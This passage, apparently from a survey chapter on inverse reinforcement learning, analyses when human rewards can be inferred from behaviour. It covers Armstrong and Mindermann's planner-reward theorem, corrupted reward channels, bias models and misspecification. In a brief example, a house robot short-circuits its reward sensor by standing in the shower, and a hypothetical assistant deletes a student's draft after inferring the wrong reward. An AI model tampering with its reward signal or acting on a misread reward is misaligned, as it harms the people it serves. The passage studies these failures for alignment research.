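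A different approach is to report the ambiguity instead of choosing one reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) start with a prior over the reward's weights and update it in rounds using the Bradley-Terry model. They treat the width of the resulting distribution as a measure of non-identifiability, and take its narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing.

This can be misleading because their approximation treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71, but the best approximation with independent weights gives about 0.10. The approximate distribution has narrowed even though the data contain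 no information about how to divide the sum between the two features.

Bou and colleagues also check the reward by retraining a model with it, and report that this reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. If both runs reached their optimum with the same reference model and λ, and the retrained model gave every answer exactly the same probability as the original did, the two rewards would have to be equivalent. Similar toxicity rates are much weaker evidence, because many different models can have the same rate.

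Researchers can also limit the reward to a few features they choose in advance. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) does this with human-written demonstrations, to train a language model rather than audit one. The fitted reward depends only on named properties of an answer and their interactions, so a person can read what it favours. The method improved the base model, and it gave further gains when applied after ordinary training on expert answers. But if the writers cared about something not on the list, the method can only attribute it to listed features that tend to occur with it, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

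## Can values and rationality be inferred together?

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator or the judge turns a reward into choices. People do not fit the standard models well. Many of their mistakes are systematic, and an observer who takes a repeated mistake for a preference will infer the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the demonstrator's rationality from the reward, so the observer cannot solve this problem just by inferring both from the same behaviour. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help.

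### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and bias. One planner returns the optimal policy for any reward, while another might plan only one step ahead or overestimate small probabilities.

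A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further demonstrations would add no information. The remaining problem is to split the known policy into a planner and a reward.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

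In the three-state example, the demonstrator's reward could be (1, 0, 0), which makes A the only good state. The planner "go to C, whatever the reward" produces the observed behaviour from this reward. The theorem's second half states that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, only planners that could never produce it, such as one that always stays put.

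A Bayesian observer runs into the same problem. To update on π, it needs the probability of π under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

The posterior over rewards is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose the observer considers the reward (0, 0.2, 1) and its negative equally probable, and believes the demonstrator picks the best policy for its reward with probability 0.9 and the worst with probability 0.1. After the observer sees the demonstrator go to C, two explanations remain: the demonstrator likes C and picks the best policy, or it dislikes C and picks the worst. The odds between them are 9 to 1, the same as the prior odds between the two planners, and further demonstrations do not change them.

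Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

### How much can the wrong reward cost?

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an assistant that doesn't know the reward can't find a policy that is reasonably good under all the candidate rewards. They study a learner whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The true reward of each state lies between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the robot observes.

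If any corruption is possible, then for every true reward R, the reward 1 − R could produce the same observations with a matching corruption function. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the shower reading is false or whether it has misjudged everything else. Over t steps, a policy's total rewards under R and 1 − R add up to t, so any increase in one total lowers the other by the same amount.

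For planners, the mirror image of R is −R. As before, J^π(R) is the expected total reward of policy π and J*(R) is the highest possible total. Let J_min(R) be the lowest. The loss of π under R is J*(R) − J^π(R). Under −R the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the loss is J^π(R) − J_min(R). Adding the two losses gives

J*(R) − J_min(R)

whatever π is, so at least one of them is half of this or more. The sum is also the largest loss that any policy can have under R. Choosing the R for which it is largest gives the theorem: every policy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy.

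An assistant that starts in A in the three-state example and goes to C loses nothing under the reward (0, 0.2, 1) but loses 9 under its negative. If it stays in A, it loses 9 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Choosing between these plans with a single coin toss gives an average loss of 4.5 under either reward, and no policy has a smaller average loss under both. If rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 20, so any policy could lose at least 10.

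Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising, because unlimited corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. They get positive results by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

In the reviews NIPS published with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018), one reviewer argued that this part was hardly new, since the planner plays the same role as the corruption function. The reviewer considered the claim about simplicity the real contribution.

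### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh's method of watching an agent in many environments depends on knowing that the agent is optimal. Several environments can be treated as one large environment whose states record which one the agent is in. A single policy then describes the agent's behaviour in all of them, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy as it does to any other.

For example, if the agent plans optimally, its choice of B when C was closed shows that it likes B at least as much as A. An observer who allows every planner learns only that the policy includes "go to B when C is closed". The behavior of the earlier agent that misjudged probabilities eventually contradicted the assumption of optimal planning, but if any planner is possible, no behavior can contradict the observer's assumptions.

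The method fails even with two very simple planners. An agent that picks the worst policy for −R behaves exactly like one that picks the best policy for R, in every environment. In the halving experiment, the same choices give the reward (0, 0.2, 1) if the observer assumes that the agent maximises reward, and (1, 0.8, 0) if the observer assumes that the agent minimises it.

### Five explanations of "always go to C"

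Armstrong and Mindermann build further explanations from a few simple definitions. The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The negative of a planner, −p, returns for each reward what p returns for the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). The reward R_π is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action.

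If the agent moves by pressing a button for A, B or C, all of these pairs produce "always go to C":

| Planner | Reward | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | 0 in A, 0.2 in B, 1 in C | Go to C |
| Picks the worst policy | 0 in A, −0.2 in B, −1 in C | Go to A |
| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for pressing C, 0 otherwise | Press C |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for pressing C, 0 otherwise | Press anything except C |

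The first row is the sensible pair, and the second is its double negation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because anyone who knows the policy can write them down without learning anything about the person.

Under the greedy pair, the person never makes a mistake, because they only want to take the actions they take. An assistant with that reward copies the demonstrator, so swapping buttons A and C misleads it, as it did the agent with the short-sighted reward. Assistants with the second or fifth reward avoid C from the start.

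### Does simplicity pick the right pair?

The usual way around results like Theorem 1 is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. For example, many curves can pass through the same ten points, but if a straight line passes through all of them, it is a better guess than a complicated curve.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K_L(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in the computer language L that outputs x. A simplicity prior gives x a weight of roughly 2^(−K_L(x)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

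The argument uses six basic operations:

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward R_π |

Combining these functions turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Applying f₃, then f₅, then f₁ gives (p_π, 0), and applying f₃, then f₆, then f₂ gives the greedy pair (p_g, R_π). Applying f₄ to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one. None of this should take much code. For instance, the greedy planner needs little more than a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far.

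A language is c-reasonable if these three combinations, and f₄ alone, each add at most c bits to the complexity of any pair. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). The proof extends the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair so that it computes the policy and repackages it as a degenerate pair. This extension adds at most c bits.

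Proposition 8 states that (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R). This follows because f₄ turns each pair into the other.

Proposition 8 is the more damaging result because negation adds so little to a program. A program that picks the policy with the highest total reward needs only a reversed comparison to pick the one with the lowest, and changing the signs of the rewards is just as easy. Control engineers routinely write programs that minimise a penalty. Such a program could be identical to one for an agent that wants −R and always fails to get it, and the two descriptions differ only in whether the numbers are labelled penalties or rewards. If an observer gives R and −R equal probability, the average reward is zero everywhere, so the observer has learned nothing about what to do.

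Proposition 7 is compatible with a simplicity prior that strongly favours the sensible pair over the degenerate pairs, if the sensible pair were the simplest one. A difference of ten bits is tiny compared with the complexity of a human being, but it changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The NIPS reviewer of the submitted version raised a related concern, that the constant might be large and that the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with it.

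### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the complexity of the "reasonable" pair to be well above the minimum, which they state as Conjecture 9 but do not prove. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality. They point out that anyone who could define this formally would already have solved most of the problem.

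They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that a sensible pair contains a huge amount of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large this bias is in every situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Measured by their own rewards, the indifferent and greedy pairs never lose anything, and the anti-greedy pair loses the same amount at every step.

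This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, because it already covers how everybody responds to chocolate and wine. The conjecture is about the difference in complexity between the two. That difference could be very small for a chess program. A table of the program's moves in every position would be extremely long, so the shortest description of its behaviour is probably the program itself, with a search procedure as the planner and winning as the reward. The indifferent planner would have to contain that same program plus an instruction to ignore the reward it is given. In this case the sensible pair might well be the simplest.

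Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is that splitting a known policy into biases and preferences involves many choices that the policy does not settle. In a study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people judge their own values. A particular split therefore also contains information about who made it and when.

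A sensible pair lets us compute both the policy and the size of every bias, so it must be at least about as complex as the shortest program that outputs both. Conjecture 9 therefore depends on whether a short program can turn a description of the policy into a list of biases. In the chess case it can, because the description already contains the goal. Nobody knows whether the shortest description of a person contains that person's goals.

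The submitted version assumed that the biases were complex even given the policy. One reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without data from people.

The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Economists' theory of revealed preference assumes that people choose what they want. This is often a good approximation, but it fails when somebody misses a goal they could have reached. Armstrong and Mindermann call this history indicative but not a proof. Physicists have not found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude from this that the laws must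 be more complex than a list of everything that happens.

### Would another measure of simplicity help?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an unsolved problem. The definition of c-reasonable excludes a language designed this way unless c is enormous.

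A less artificial language might have built-in concepts for wanting, forgetting and giving in to temptation. The sensible pair could have a short description in that language, much as other people's motives often seem obvious to us. But the language's designer would then have supplied the missing assumption by choosing those concepts.

Another idea is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks wasteful because it runs the policy once for every action to find out which one the policy takes. In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by giving the planner the reward as a program. The planner can then check whether the program encodes a policy and, if so, run the policy once. The indifferent planner doesn't need this shortcut. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum for two measures that combine length with time.

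Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner does not work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but an observer could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

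These examples do not cover every way of favouring simple explanations. In a note introducing Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that its proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive but not conclusive about the regularisation methods that machine learning researchers use.

### Looking inside the agent

So far the prior has applied to explanations of the policy. But a brain is a physical mechanism, and an observer could also ask which planner and reward best describe how it works. If the brain compares the expected results of several actions before choosing one, for example, that would be evidence against the indifferent planner.

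Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where such evidence helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one hand can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. Her call makes sense if she wants money and relies on the probabilities. It also makes sense if she has fallen for Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money.

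That conclusion depends on knowing what the parts of the procedure represent. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" might store something else, and neurons have no labels. We could also watch Alice when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her actions requires assumptions about how she plans.

In another case, even knowing an agent's complete mechanism is not enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent that can press button 0 or button 1, and a third button, X, that only an outsider can press. The agent's entire program is to press 0 until somebody presses X, then press 1 until somebody presses X again, and so on. The agent might want to press 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery, or it might want to press 1, with X freeing it from a tiresome obligation. It might also always do what it wants, with X changing which button it enjoys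 pressing.

One commenter on the post replied that biology could settle the matter, because X damages the agent if it reduces the agent's evolutionary fitness. This takes fitness as the standard for what the agent ought to pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that standard for people, whose goals are certainly not the same as maximizing fitness.

Steven Byrnes raised the general issue in an exchange with Armstrong on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He guessed that Armstrong thought even a perfect model of a brain would not help without a function that computes the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. That function would be easier to write if the brain had a clearly separate goal component. But perhaps no part of a brain corresponds to preferences, and they exist only in an outsider's interpretation of the whole. A prior over mechanisms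 can therefore exclude some strange planners, but somebody still has to decide which parts or patterns of the mechanism count as the reward.

### Do equal predictions make the difference empty?

All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them may seem unimportant. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to the choice between general relativity and a joke theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish the two theories, so either one works equally well for making predictions.

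Physics also has degenerate explanations. For example, the initial state of the universe could be an empty void, with a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. The construction behind Proposition 7 applies here too, so preferences are not the only case with degenerate explanations of nearly minimal complexity. Physicists can partly check their split between laws and initial conditions by preparing a new starting state and testing whether the same laws still hold. Testing a planner in the same way would mean giving a person a new reward while leaving the planner unchanged. An experimenter can offer the person money, but must again make an assumption about their reward, namely that they now want the money.

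The more important difference is how people use the result. An assistant takes the reward out of the pair and optimises it, whereas nobody tries to optimise the initial conditions of the universe. One commenter on Armstrong's post illustrates this with a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Perhaps they would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. By the same reasoning, perhaps avoiding heroin is the mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it. Both explanations can fit everything the person does, but an assistant would give very different help depending on which one it accepted.

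The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose somebody alters the demonstrator's brain in the three-state example so that the demonstrator always goes to A. Under one pair, the agent is rational throughout and now wants A, so the change did no harm. Under another, the agent still wants C but can no longer act on that, and now loses 9 when it starts in A. Both pairs predict the same behaviour before and after the change. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward as putting them in a situation where their behaviour loses a lot of it, so whether the change overrode the demonstrator's reward depends on the pair.

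This is a reason to care about the difference, but it does not show that one pair is true. Another commenter argued that unless an agent was built from a planner and a reward, ways of splitting its behaviour into the two can only be more or less useful. On this view, an observer must first decide what the split is for, which also cannot be inferred from behaviour.

### How do people manage it?

People judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* pointed out that ordinary life depends on this ability. Another replied that it works mainly between people with similar backgrounds.

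Some of this success is only prediction, and any compatible pair is enough for that. But people also agree about which actions are mistakes, and Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observing behaviour. The agreement does not show that these assumptions are correct. Children may learn some of them from what adults say about motives, but only if the children already treat those statements as evidence of what people want.

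The paper thus cites disagreement about rationality to argue that the sensible pair is complex, and agreement to argue that people share assumptions. These claims are compatible if people agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones. Hardly anybody thinks that a person who trips wanted to fall, while people who have thought carefully about the Allais paradox still disagree about it.

If some cases are easy to judge, a few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer the reward. One commenter told Armstrong that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and argued that this choice alone was enough to reject the negated rewards, which would have favoured stabbing. Armstrong agreed that such evidence eliminates many candidates. But he expected many wrong rewards that are simpler than the right one to remain, so that excluding them all would amount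 to specifying the right reward by hand. The commenter thought the remaining share of harmful rewards would be small, but neither of them had a way to measure it.

In the three-state example, a wrong pair of reward and planner can still satisfy the observer's rules. Suppose the observer requires that the reward depends only on the state, that it is not constant, and that the demonstrator earns more of it than random behaviour would. These rules exclude all four alternatives in the table, but they allow the reward (0, 1.2, 1) with a planner that goes to C out of habit whenever it can and otherwise plans perfectly. Under this reward, starting from A, the demonstrator earns 9, random behaviour earns 6.6 and the best policy earns 10.8. An assistant that accepted this explanation would take the demonstrator to B and keep it there to help it overcome its habit. If the true reward is (0, 0.2, 1),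 the demonstrator earns 7.2 less as a result.

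## Which assumptions about the planner make inference possible, and what if they are wrong?

An observer who allows every planner learns nothing about the reward, and a few sensible rules still don't exclude a planner that goes to C out of habit. The observer has to assume something more specific about how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Some researchers assume a particular bias and infer only its strength. Others allow a very wide range of planners and fit one to data, but they need a different assumption to rule out absurd explanations.

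### A named bias of unknown strength

A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. An observer who treats mistakes as random noise may predict the smoking very well and still conclude that the person wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for modelling specific biases. The main bias it models is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where the constant k sets the strength of the bias.

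With k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But after 30 days, the person takes the $100 instead. An agent with an ordinary discount factor never changes its mind like this, because each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number.

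Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee these reversals, from sophisticated agents, who do. In their example, a walker sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop just before the café and eats a doughnut instead. An identical shop was closer to the starting point, so a walker who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to that one.

Suppose the closer doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the other one is four and the café is five. Let a doughnut be worth 10 and the café u, and ignore noise. A naive walker sets out for the café only if u / (1 + 5k) exceeds 10 / (1 + 3k). Standing at the second doughnut shop, the walker stops there only if 10 exceeds u / (1 + k). The possible values of the café depend on the strength of the bias:

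| Strength k | Value of the café |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | no value fits |
| 0.5 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 | 15 to 20 |
| 3 | 16 to 40 |

The walk doesn't determine k or u, but in every row that fits, the walker prefers the café to the doughnut. The assumption reduces an unlimited choice of planners to a single unknown number, and the data restrict that number too.

The full method also allows noisy choices and false beliefs. It starts with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each unknown and computes a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs and biases. In one test, the agent chose the doughnut shop in two of three episodes, yet the posterior probability that it preferred the café was 0.59. When the model excluded time inconsistency, the method inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

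A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, though it would be higher if the observer's prior gave less weight to very noisy choices. To check whether such inferences are plausible, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two earlier episodes in which the walker went efficiently to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the walker's behaviour. Explanations that involved temptation got the highest ratings. The method therefore agrees with human judgement, but the study can't show that either is correct, because the walker was fictional and had no actual preferences.

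Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

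### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner instead. They assumed the demonstrator plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also not enough to identify the reward, because it does not exclude a demonstrator that always minimises its reward.

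They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, it can use ordinary machine learning to learn about the planner, because it sees both the planner's inputs and its outputs. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state example wants to reach B in one of these tasks. If it goes to B, it is not minimising its reward, and if it goes to C anyway, the observer has found its habit of going to C. To apply this to a task with an unknown reward, the observer has to assume that the demonstrator has the same habit there. The observer must also get the known rewards from a source other than the demonstrator's behaviour.

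The planner in their experiments was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers carry out an approximate version of the Bellman update. It takes an environment and a reward and returns the probability of each action. The method has two steps:

1. On tasks with known rewards, adjust the network's weights until its action probabilities match the demonstrator's.
2. On the other tasks, keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward until the probabilities match.

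When no rewards are known, the program must fit the weights and rewards together, and it is biased toward planners close to the optimal one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this approach as starting from a noisily rational planner and letting it adapt to the behaviour, and they call it a promising first try.

Shah and colleagues simulated five demonstrators moving around a grid where steps sometimes went sideways. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. Another looked only a few steps ahead. The last two misjudged the risk of slipping, one because it was overconfident and the other because it was too cautious.

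In the experiment, learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the gain from learning the bias by a wide margin, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. This result reflects the limits of planning networks in 2019 more than a problem with the assumptions, and a more accurate network could change it. The demonstrators were also simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether people plan in the same way across tasks.

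### Which actions count as mistakes?

Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that modelling human error is the hard part of the problem, even with unlimited data. For example, a perfect model of the walker's behaviour could predict the stop for a doughnut, and an assistant relying on that prediction alone could fetch the doughnut sooner. To help the walker reach the café, the assistant needs to know that stopping was a mistake, which is a claim about the planner that better predictions of behaviour would not supply.

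In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice's call alone fits two exactly opposite rewards. They assume that the parts of a decision procedure mean what they appear to mean, which lets an observer who can read Alice's procedure choose between the two rewards. They do not offer a way to apply this assumption to brains.

### Can an observer infer how patient somebody is?

Even an unbiased agent's planner has unknown parts, such as its discount factor γ. Economists often assume a value for γ, and in the three-state example an observer has little choice but to do the same. If the reward depends only on the state, the noisy demonstrator's log-ratios of 0.18 and 0.90 give reward differences of 0.18/γ and 0.90/γ. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 and the reward (0, 0.2, 1) therefore behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.5 and the reward (0, 0.36, 1.8).

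Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that certain restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor if the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. A common one, called an exclusion restriction, is that some variable affects the agent's future but not its immediate reward. An agent that responds to this variable must be doing so because it cares about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

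For example, take people who read a serial novel and can quit before any chapter. Quitting has a reward of 0 and ends the process. With λ = 1, the probability of quitting in state s is exp(0 − V(s)), so the observer can read the soft values directly from the quitting rates:

V(s) = −log π(quit | s)

log [π(read | s) / π(quit | s)] = R(s) + γV(s′)

Now suppose chapters X and Y are equally enjoyable, but 5% of readers quit before the chapter after X and 20% quit before the chapter after Y. The values of these next chapters differ by log(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39. If 6.7% of readers quit before X and 20% quit before Y, the left-hand side of the second equation differs by 1.25. R(s) is the same for both chapters, so it cancels, and γ = 1.25 / 1.39 = 0.90.

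The answer holds only if readers enjoy X and Y equally. If they like X more than Y by 0.42, the same quitting rates imply a discount factor γ of 0.6. The calculation is unusually simple because the exit has a known value. Without an exit of known value, the values themselves depend on γ, and more than one γ may satisfy the equation.

Exit options do occur in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Lee and colleagues use the readers' option to stop to separate immediate enjoyment from the value of continuing. Rawat and Rust also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who identify both rewards and discount factors from experts with different planning horizons.

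### False beliefs and unusual preferences

The example so far assumes that the readers know which chapter comes next. Suppose instead that they have a discount factor of 0.9 but assign a probability of only 5/6 to the right chapter. The expected values after X and Y then differ by two thirds of 1.39. An observer who assumes that the readers know the order calculates a discount factor of 0.6, mistaking their uncertainty about what comes next for less concern about the future.

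Beliefs are much harder to infer than discount factors because there are so many of them. In the three-state example, the demonstrator may have a belief about where each of three actions leads from each of three states, and describing these beliefs takes 18 independent probabilities. Adding nine rewards and a discount factor makes 28 unknowns, but the policy provides only six numbers.

Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs by watching what happens after each action. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and point out that methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still rely on it implicitly.

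The assumption fails in ordinary situations. In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, a walker takes a long route to the vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The route is evidence of a taste for noodles only if the walker believed the noodle shop was open. The method therefore returns a joint distribution in which a strong liking for noodles is correlated with a belief that the shop was open.

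When the reward is clear, an observer can use choices to infer the planner's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. If we assign a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and restrict the form of the players' beliefs, we can infer what they believe about their chances from where they choose to serve. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

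That conclusion depends on the assumed reward. Suppose a tennis player wins 64% of points when serving down the middle and 60% when serving wide, but always serves wide. The player may overestimate the success rate of wide serves by at least four percentage points, or may enjoy them enough to give up an average of 0.04 points per serve. The first explanation is far more plausible for a professional, but it might not be for someone playing with friends.

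Beliefs also change as people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching a demonstrator that is still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average loss compared with the best policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero, or that its behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

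An observer can infer the wrong reward if the demonstrator is still learning. Suppose the noisy demonstrator in the three-state example first tries all moves equally often for 1,000 steps, then behaves as usual for another 1,000. An observer who pools all 2,000 choices infers the reward (0, 0.08, 0.50) instead of (0, 0.2, 1), because the demonstrator's early ignorance looks like weak preferences. Discarding the early choices would solve the problem, but only if the observer can tell when the learning ended.

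### How wrong can the model be?

Every model of a person is wrong to some extent, so the practical question is which errors lead to a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Let f be the observer's model, a function from rewards to policies, and let g be the way the demonstrator really behaves. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R_H for which

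f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to this error if every such R_H is equivalent to R* for the intended use. In other words, for all rewards

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

This resembles the earlier test of whether data are sufficient, except that the demonstrator follows a different function from the one the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate also require that the data be sufficient when the model is correct and that the demonstrator never behave in a way the model rules out.

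They consider two kinds of equivalence, having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies in the same order. The table shows which real demonstrators each model can tolerate:

| Observer's model | Optimal policies are still right if the demonstrator | Ranking of all policies is still right if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, takes every optimal action | fits the model exactly | no guarantee, even if the model is correct |
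| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Entropy-regularised | meets a condition with no simple description | is entropy-regularised with any λ |

The Boltzmann model can therefore be wrong about the demonstrator and still work well if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state example picks C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, whatever the sizes of the rewards. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and a state-only reward infers (0, 0, 2.31). The best policy under this reward is still to go to C. But the inferred reward loses the ranking of A and B, so it doesn't help if C becomes unreachable.

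The result also shows that biases do the most damage to inference when they make a wrong action the most common one. Random slips are harmless for this purpose, as is any bias that leaves the best action the most common. But if a walker gives in to temptation more often than not, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will mistake the doughnut for the goal.

Even confusing the two standard noisy models can cause this. In the version where C is a dead end, the entropy-regularised demonstrator in A moves to B with probability 0.42, stays in A with probability 0.35 and moves to C with probability 0.23. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that B is the best choice and C the worst. An assistant that goes to B and stays there earns 1.8 starting from A, when it could have earned 9.

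These results only classify two rewards as equivalent or not, so they don't show how large an error in the reward results from a given error in the model. A small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. If an entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1 almost always chooses C, but chooses A once in a thousand times instead of once in a million, its policy has barely changed. But the inferred gap between the rewards of C and A falls from about 15.4 to 7.7, because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability.

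### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

None of the three standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which potential shaping and next-state redistribution leave the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions do not affect what happens next. They find the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

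The three-state example shows how it can go wrong. The noisy demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.5. With λ = 1, the rewards that fit are then log π(a | s) − 0.5v(s′) + v(s) for any function v. Setting v(A) = 5 and v(B) = v(C) = 0 gives:

| Current state | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 3.64 | 4.36 |
| B or C | −4.04 | −1.36 | −0.64 |

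An entropy-regularised agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.5 behaves exactly like the demonstrator. But if an assistant optimises the same reward with the correct discount factor of 0.9, staying in A is worth 9.6, while going to C and staying there is worth −1.4. The assistant therefore settles in A and loses 9 under the true reward. This happens because the shaping terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.5, but at 0.9 they leave a bonus of 0.4 × 5 = 2 for every arrival in A.

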